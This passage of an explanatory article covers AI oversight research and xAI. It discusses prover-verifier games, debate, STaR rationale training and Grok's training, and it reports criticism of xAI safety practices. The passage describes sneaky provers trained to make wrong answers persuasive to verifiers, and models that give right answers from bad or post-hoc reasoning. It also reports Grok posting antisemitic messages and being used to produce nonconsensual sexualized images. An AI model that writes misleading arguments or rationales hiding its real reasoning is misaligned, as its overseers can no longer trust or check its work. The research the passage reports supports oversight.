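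The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was too weak, and the provers' solutions degenerated. One with as much compute as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. The "tell" from the 2021 experiments also reappeared. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could distinguish helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly, so a verifier could have scored well by recognizing their style. In the last round, the classifier did little better than chance. When the researchers tried a reward that put correctness ahead of persuasion, the styles stayed distinct and the verifier didn't steadily become more robust.

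All of this training depended on an answer key, and the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the key. A solution that turned 16/64 into 1/4 by crossing out the sixes would therefore have taught the verifier to accept that method. The sneaky prover doesn't fix this, because it is rewarded for wrong answers. The game makes it harder for a wrong answer to look right, but it doesn't directly penalize bad reasoning that reaches a correct one.

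### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had made the legibility tax larger than necessary by requiring the model to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result for a reader. This would also avoid putting pressure on the original reasoning, since such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

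Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built such a system. They trained a solver only for correct answers, froze it, and then trained a translator to turn its solutions into something a smaller verifier could check. A sneaky translator, which received the true answer so that it knew what to avoid, wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the accuracies were:

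| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax has almost disappeared, but the design nearly guarantees that result. Kim and Lee rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy could hardly have differed from the solver's. It matters more whether the translations are easier to check, and the study had no human judges. Kim and Lee did observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. They also pointed out another possible reason the ordinary game did badly, which is that their version gave the prover no chance to reason before writing its proof.

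A translator that keeps a wrong answer can make it more persuasive. This is a serious risk because the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee addressed it during training by reversing part of the reward whenever the solver was wrong, which again requires an answer key. In those cases, the translator lost reward for an especially convincing argument.

They call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if it changes the reasoning. Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right may not mind, provided the new argument is valid. But the translation can't show how the solver reached its answer, so it is little use to someone worried about what the solver is doing.

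### Questions, opponents and fixed checkers

In the games so far, the prover sends one message or solution and the verifier decides whether to accept it. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that this severely restricts which problems the game can handle. If the verifier gets a single message and must never accept a false claim, the game can handle only problems in NP, the class whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. If the verifier can ask a series of questions and has a limited chance of error, the game can handle problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

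Hammond and Adam-Day also found that the 2021 guarantee fails once the verifier has some chance of error. In their counterexample, one input is much more common than the others. Because the 2021 losses are averages, the verifier does best by getting the common input right, even if that leaves it easy to fool on a rare one. Their version scores both networks on their worst cases, which restores the link between equilibrium and a valid proof system. But worst cases are difficult to train on, and their experiments didn't use the more advanced methods that the theory requires.

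In a practical test, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge whether Python programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every version of the game beat a verifier working alone, and the versions with several rounds of questions improved accuracy the most, by around 11%. But the training method had made the lone verifier reject too many correct programs. Its accuracy rose greatly when the researchers corrected for this, so part of the game's advantage probably came from a weak baseline.

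*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) also addresses over-rejection. It adapts the helpful and sneaky roles to a system that searches for evidence and then answers. The sneaky searcher supplies evidence that is sufficient but hard to use, to teach the answering model not to give up on questions it could answer.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, the best-known alternative, in which two provers argue for different answers in front of a judge. The judge doesn't have to find every flaw alone, because each prover has a reason to point out the other's. A prover-verifier game has no opposing prover, so catching flaws depends entirely on what the verifier has learned to check. Anil and colleagues thought the debate proposal relied on the contest itself to make the result robust, whereas they wanted to use a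 contest to discover good methods of proof.

The experiments don't settle which is better. OpenAI's judges never saw a helpful and a sneaky solution side by side. Kirchner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human judges did better with debate than with a similar one-sided arrangement. In the Python test, the games with several rounds of questions had the highest accuracy at first. After Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training method, debate was particularly good at reducing the number of programs the verifier got wrong on every attempt.

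Theoretical results also depend on the details of the game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the prover commit first, the order that failed in 2021. This order works there because the payoffs are different, and a prover that always answers correctly wins against any opponent. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) explores how to use a single untrusted prover without the extra work this usually requires of the verifier compared with debate. It relies on the ability of whoever runs an AI model to rewind it to an earlier point in the conversation, which nobody can do to a human witness.

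People can also write the verifier by hand, which removes the risk that training has left it with blind spots. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) did this for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, a prover can show that 6 divides both and that 6 = 18 − 12. Any number that divides 12 and 18 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. No prover could construct a similar proof for a wrong answer. The paper's small model gave the right answer 98.6% of the time and proved it 96.7% of the time. A model that gave no proofs was right 99.8% of the time, about one percentage point more often. But somebody has to know how to check an answer before they can write a verifier for it, and nobody knows how to do that for most questions in ordinary language.

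A trained verifier may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note that studies of AI oversight, including OpenAI's, have mostly tested whether the judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution, and much less often whether it finds the actual error. They collected difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with solutions in which experts marked the mistakes. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests understanding by giving a weaker model part of a stronger model's reasoning and seeing whether it can finish the problem.

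Harder problems would be a more relevant test for people too. OpenAI's judges checked grade-school maths, which most of them could presumably have done themselves if given more than 45 seconds. The game is supposed to help when the prover can solve problems that its human judges can't, and the OpenAI study didn't test that.

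## From STaR to Grok: reasoning models, public statements and safety at xAI

OpenAI's researchers used two checks in their game, a trained verifier and an answer key. STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner), a training method devised two years earlier by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), uses only the answer key. It is meant to teach a language model to write good rationales, the steps before a final answer. Models often do better on hard questions when they write such steps first, but paying people to write thousands of examples is expensive. Questions with known answers are much easier to find, so STaR has the model write the rationales itself.

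### How STaR works

The method repeats four steps:

1. The researchers show the model a few worked examples (ten, for questions about common sense) and have it write a rationale and an answer for every question in a training set.
2. A program compares each answer with the key and keeps the rationale if the answer is right.
3. The model tries the failed questions again with the right answer marked. If its new rationale ends at that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
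4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the rationales kept in that round, which means training it further on them. The fine-tuned model then starts the next round.

They stop when accuracy levels off. Without the hints in step 3, the model would learn nothing from the questions it failed, and it would eventually stop solving new ones.

This is close to the expert iteration that Wu and colleagues used with Thor later in 2022, but with an answer key instead of Isabelle.

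The paper also relates STaR to reinforcement learning. Let x be a question, y its correct answer, r the model's rationale and ŷ the model's answer. The expression 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

```
J  = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) ]
∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]
```

J is the expected number of questions the model answers correctly, and ∇J is the direction in which to adjust the model to raise that number. A wrong answer makes its term zero, so the attempt has no effect. A right answer makes the whole attempt, including the rationale, more likely in future. The formula does not measure whether the rationale is any good. STaR approximates this calculation by taking roughly the model's most likely attempt at each question, instead of a random sample, and by training several times on the same batch.

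### What STaR achieved

The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each, and on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompted with examples, answer only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-J, prompted with examples, rationale first | 36.6% | 3.1% |
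| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J with STaR, no hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-J with STaR, hints included | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0% | – |

The most useful comparison is with the GPT-J model trained on answers alone. STaR did better on both datasets, even though it found usable rationales for only 86.7% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 28.7% of the GSM8K problems, while the answer-only model had the whole training set. On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times its size, though people score 89%. The researchers reported STaR's best results on the CommonsenseQA development set, which may slightly overstate its accuracy. On GSM8K, the trained model still got about nine problems in ten wrong, and the hints hardly helped.

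STaR also needs a model that can already reason a little. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on addition. After 16 rounds of STaR, GPT-J got 89.5% of sums right, while a model trained on 10,000 sums without worked steps got 76.3%.

### Bad rationales that pass

GPT-J began with 36.6% of its CommonsenseQA answers right. Each question has five options, so an answer picked at random is right a fifth of the time. If GPT-J reliably answered some questions correctly and picked at random on the rest, it would have got about 21% of all the questions right reliably and another 16% by chance. More than four in ten of the rationales kept in the first round would then have accompanied answers that were right by chance. Models don't really pick at random, so this is only a rough indication of how much bad reasoning could pass a check against the answer key.

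Zelikman and colleagues published examples from their own runs. In one, the model had to choose where a small dog was likely to be barking after a squirrel ran home. It produced the argument that squirrels are not small dogs, followed by the correct answer, a tree. In another, Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model produced the argument that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, but then answered "train station", which matched the answer key. In that experiment the researchers had left some hints in the training data, and the model had apparently learned to give the marked answer regardless of its argument.

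Arithmetic was safer, because a mistake in the working nearly always produced a wrong sum. Word problems fell in between. When the model used far fewer steps than the human solution, it had usually made mistakes and reached the right number by accident. One exception was a problem about a van carrying 180 bottles of cider, beer and mixtures of the two, which asks how many bottles the first house gets if the driver delivers half of each kind. The human solution works through each kind separately. The model just halved 180, which is valid and much simpler. A checker that penalized every departure from the human solution would have rejected this answer.

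The researchers also tried replacing the hints with more varied attempts at each question. This produced more answers that were correct but based on incorrect reasoning, and training on them made the model worse. In arithmetic, its written working became nonsense and it stopped improving. They described filtering out bad reasoning when guessing is easy as "an open problem".

Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to rank the later one higher. They also preferred the model's rationales to human ones, but the human ones came from a poor collection in which "Rivers flow trough valleys" appeared more than 400 times. A rationale can also persuade a reader without showing how the model reached its answer. Zelikman and colleagues warned that a model might choose an answer first and then justify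 it, and that STaR would strengthen any bias that helped a model get the expected answers.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) lists several later projects that adopted the loop, and *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses it as a starting point for teaching models to search for a solution.

### What xAI disclosed about Grok's training

Musk, Wu, Ba and Babuschkin presented Grok 3 in a livestream on 17 February 2025. The release included two reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. xAI said in its announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), that it had used reinforcement learning to refine that reasoning. It said the larger model, Grok 3 (Think), had learned to backtrack from errors, simplify steps and check its own solutions, and could spend several minutes on a problem.

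The larger model scored 93.3% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), held only a week before. For that score, the model attempted each problem 64 times and its most common answer was used, much as with Minerva. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reported that xAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or training methods in any detail, but that the reinforcement learning had used mainly maths and coding problems. xAI described the model's mind as "completely open" to users, but *Grok 3 Scales Up* reported that they could see only some of the reasoning.

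Grok 4 followed on 9 July 2025. xAI said in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 processors. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and it had normally taken most of the computing power. xAI also reported that new infrastructure and algorithms had made training six times as efficient in its use of computing power, and that it had extended its "verifiable training data" from mostly maths and code to many other fields. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, highlighted xAI's statement that it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3.

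xAI made large claims for the result, and outsiders confirmed at least one. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, told Scientific American that his organization had tested Grok 4 on puzzles that xAI's team couldn't access and had approved the results shown at the launch. On ARC-AGI-2, one of the foundation's tests, xAI reported 15.9%, nearly double the previous best among commercial models. A version called Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several lines of reasoning in parallel, scored 61.9% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. That contest asks for full proofs, so it tests more of the reasoning than the AIME does.

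Neither announcement mentions STaR. 鹭羽 describes Grok 3's ability to think first, backtrack and check its work as built on Wu's years of research. STaR and Grok 3's training are similar in that a model practises on problems whose answers a program can presumably check. But by 2025 many laboratories were training reasoning models this way, and xAI has not said where its method came from. Reinforcement learning also commonly penalizes failed attempts, while STaR discards them.

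If xAI rewarded only final results, it could have rewarded bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Competition maths leaves less room for luck than CommonsenseQA, because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. But reinforcement learning usually relies on many varied attempts at each problem, and in the STaR experiments, varied attempts led to more right answers from wrong steps. xAI hasn't said whether it also checked the steps.

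### Wu's part in Grok

Wu led the reasoning team and was responsible for developing xAI's foundation models, according to The Decoder. 鹭羽 writes that he was the team's central figure by the time Grok 3 came out. LatestLY credits him as a key contributor to Grok's reasoning, "including work on STaR, Minerva, and AlphaGeometry", but those were research projects outside xAI, not parts of Grok.

These descriptions show that he was senior and responsible for the relevant area, but not which ideas in Grok were his. xAI's two announcements name no individual researchers.

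In Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!*, a transcript of the Grok 4 livestream, one speaker explains that rewards can train a model to reason from first principles and correct its own mistakes. He also describes using ten times more computing power for reinforcement learning than any other model had. He was probably Ba, whom Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, credits with the same claim. The remarks are easy to misattribute to Wu, but the speaker then hands over to "Tony" (Wu), who presents the benchmark scores.

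### What Wu has said in public

Wu's public remarks are mostly about reasoning and mathematics. When xAI's founders introduced themselves in a live audio session on X in mid-July 2023, he said his dream was to solve the hardest problems in mathematics with AI. According to the automatic transcript on Readwise, he said the previous year's progress had convinced him and his collaborators that "we're not far from our dream". He said this a little over three years before the AI proofs of autumn 2026.

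Musk then encouraged the founders to boast a bit, and Wu named two achievements. Minerva had scored higher than the average high-school student in exams, and his team had made progress in autoformalization, which he valued for grounding facts and reasoning. At xAI, he said, they were pursuing "almost a hybrid approach of these two". This was his most specific statement about xAI's research plans. Such a hybrid would have combined Minerva's fluent prose with a much stricter check than an answer key. Neither Grok announcement mentions a proof assistant. The team may have dropped the plan, or pursued it without publishing anything.

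At the Grok 3 launch, Wu said that a good AI has to criticize its own work, verify solutions, backtrack and reason from first principles, according to Business Today's *The Birth of Grok-3*. That account is dramatized, and its wording may not be exact. At the Grok 4 launch, according to Buntz, Wu said that xAI was "putting a lot of compute into reasoning and RL" (reinforcement learning). Wu also reported that Grok 4 Heavy had solved more than half of the text-only questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems on which earlier models had scored in single digits.

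Wu made no forecast in these statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or about superintelligence. He came closest in his farewell post, with a line about a small team armed with AI that Orland (2026), in *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*, quotes as ending "and redefine what's possible". The line is about how much AI can multiply the work of a few people, and it gives no date for machines that surpass them. Orland wondered whether "small team" hinted at why Wu left xAI, which reportedly had 1,200 employees by March 2025.

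His colleagues were less reserved. In the 2023 session, Yang said he wanted to make something smarter than himself, and Kosic called monopoly by a few companies the biggest danger of AI. Musk argued that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, and he called for government oversight. According to Fortune (2023), he also said that AGI was going to happen and that one could be "either a spectator or a participant". Ba predicted in his farewell post that self-improving AI systems would probably be running within twelve months. Wu made no such prediction in his post a day earlier.

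Wu said nothing about alignment, regulation or the dangers of advanced AI in his remarks at the launches or in his farewell. Product launches are a poor place to look for such views, so his silence there is weak evidence of what he believes. His papers come closer to the subject. STaR, to which he and Zelikman contributed equally, warns that a rationale may hide how a model chose its answer. That matters to anyone who hopes to supervise an AI by reading its reasoning, but it is a technical caution and takes no position on how companies or governments should act.

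### Criticism of xAI's safety practices

Nolan reported that Ba led research and safety at xAI. As a co-founder who reported directly to Musk, Wu may have had some influence over the company's conduct, but none of the reports on the controversies below links him to the decisions involved.

The company had announced some safety measures. At its launch, xAI's website named Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, according to Fortune (2023). In February 2025 the company released a Risk Management Framework, and in the Grok 3 announcement it expressed particular interest in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. Prover-verifier games are meant to address the same problem.

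On 8 July 2025, the day before the Grok 4 launch, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, as CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update* reported. The messages praised Hitler and referred to Grok as "MechaHitler". xAI said it was removing the posts. It also said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X, and that user reports helped it find where training needed to improve, according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025). Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. Engadget (2025) criticized him for talking about Grok for almost an hour at the launch without mentioning the posts.

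Musk's explanation may be true, but it describes a serious fault in a chatbot that replies to strangers in public. If xAI had to add a block on hate speech afterwards, whatever it had in place before was inadequate. The episode also shows that training on verifiable answers can make a model much better at competition maths without teaching it anything about what it should refuse to post.

*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* noted that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Buntz added that the company had given no figures for how often the model made things up. The launch announcement lists benchmark scores and data-security certifications but no safety test results, so outsiders couldn't judge what xAI had tested for. The February framework came out five months before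 the model, so it couldn't provide this information either.

Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok to flood X with sexualized images of real people who had not consented. Nolan also reported allegations of sexualized images of children and said that governments around the world were scrutinizing the chatbot. xAI said that it had updated Grok to block such images. The Decoder wrote that the company gave way only under pressure from the authorities. On 15 January, DoNews reported that X had barred Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing ones, tightened the rules on images of minors and limited image generation to paying users. The first two changes address the abuse directly. Charging for the tool reduces the number of people who can use it and makes them easier to trace, but it doesn't stop a subscriber from getting a harmful image past the block.
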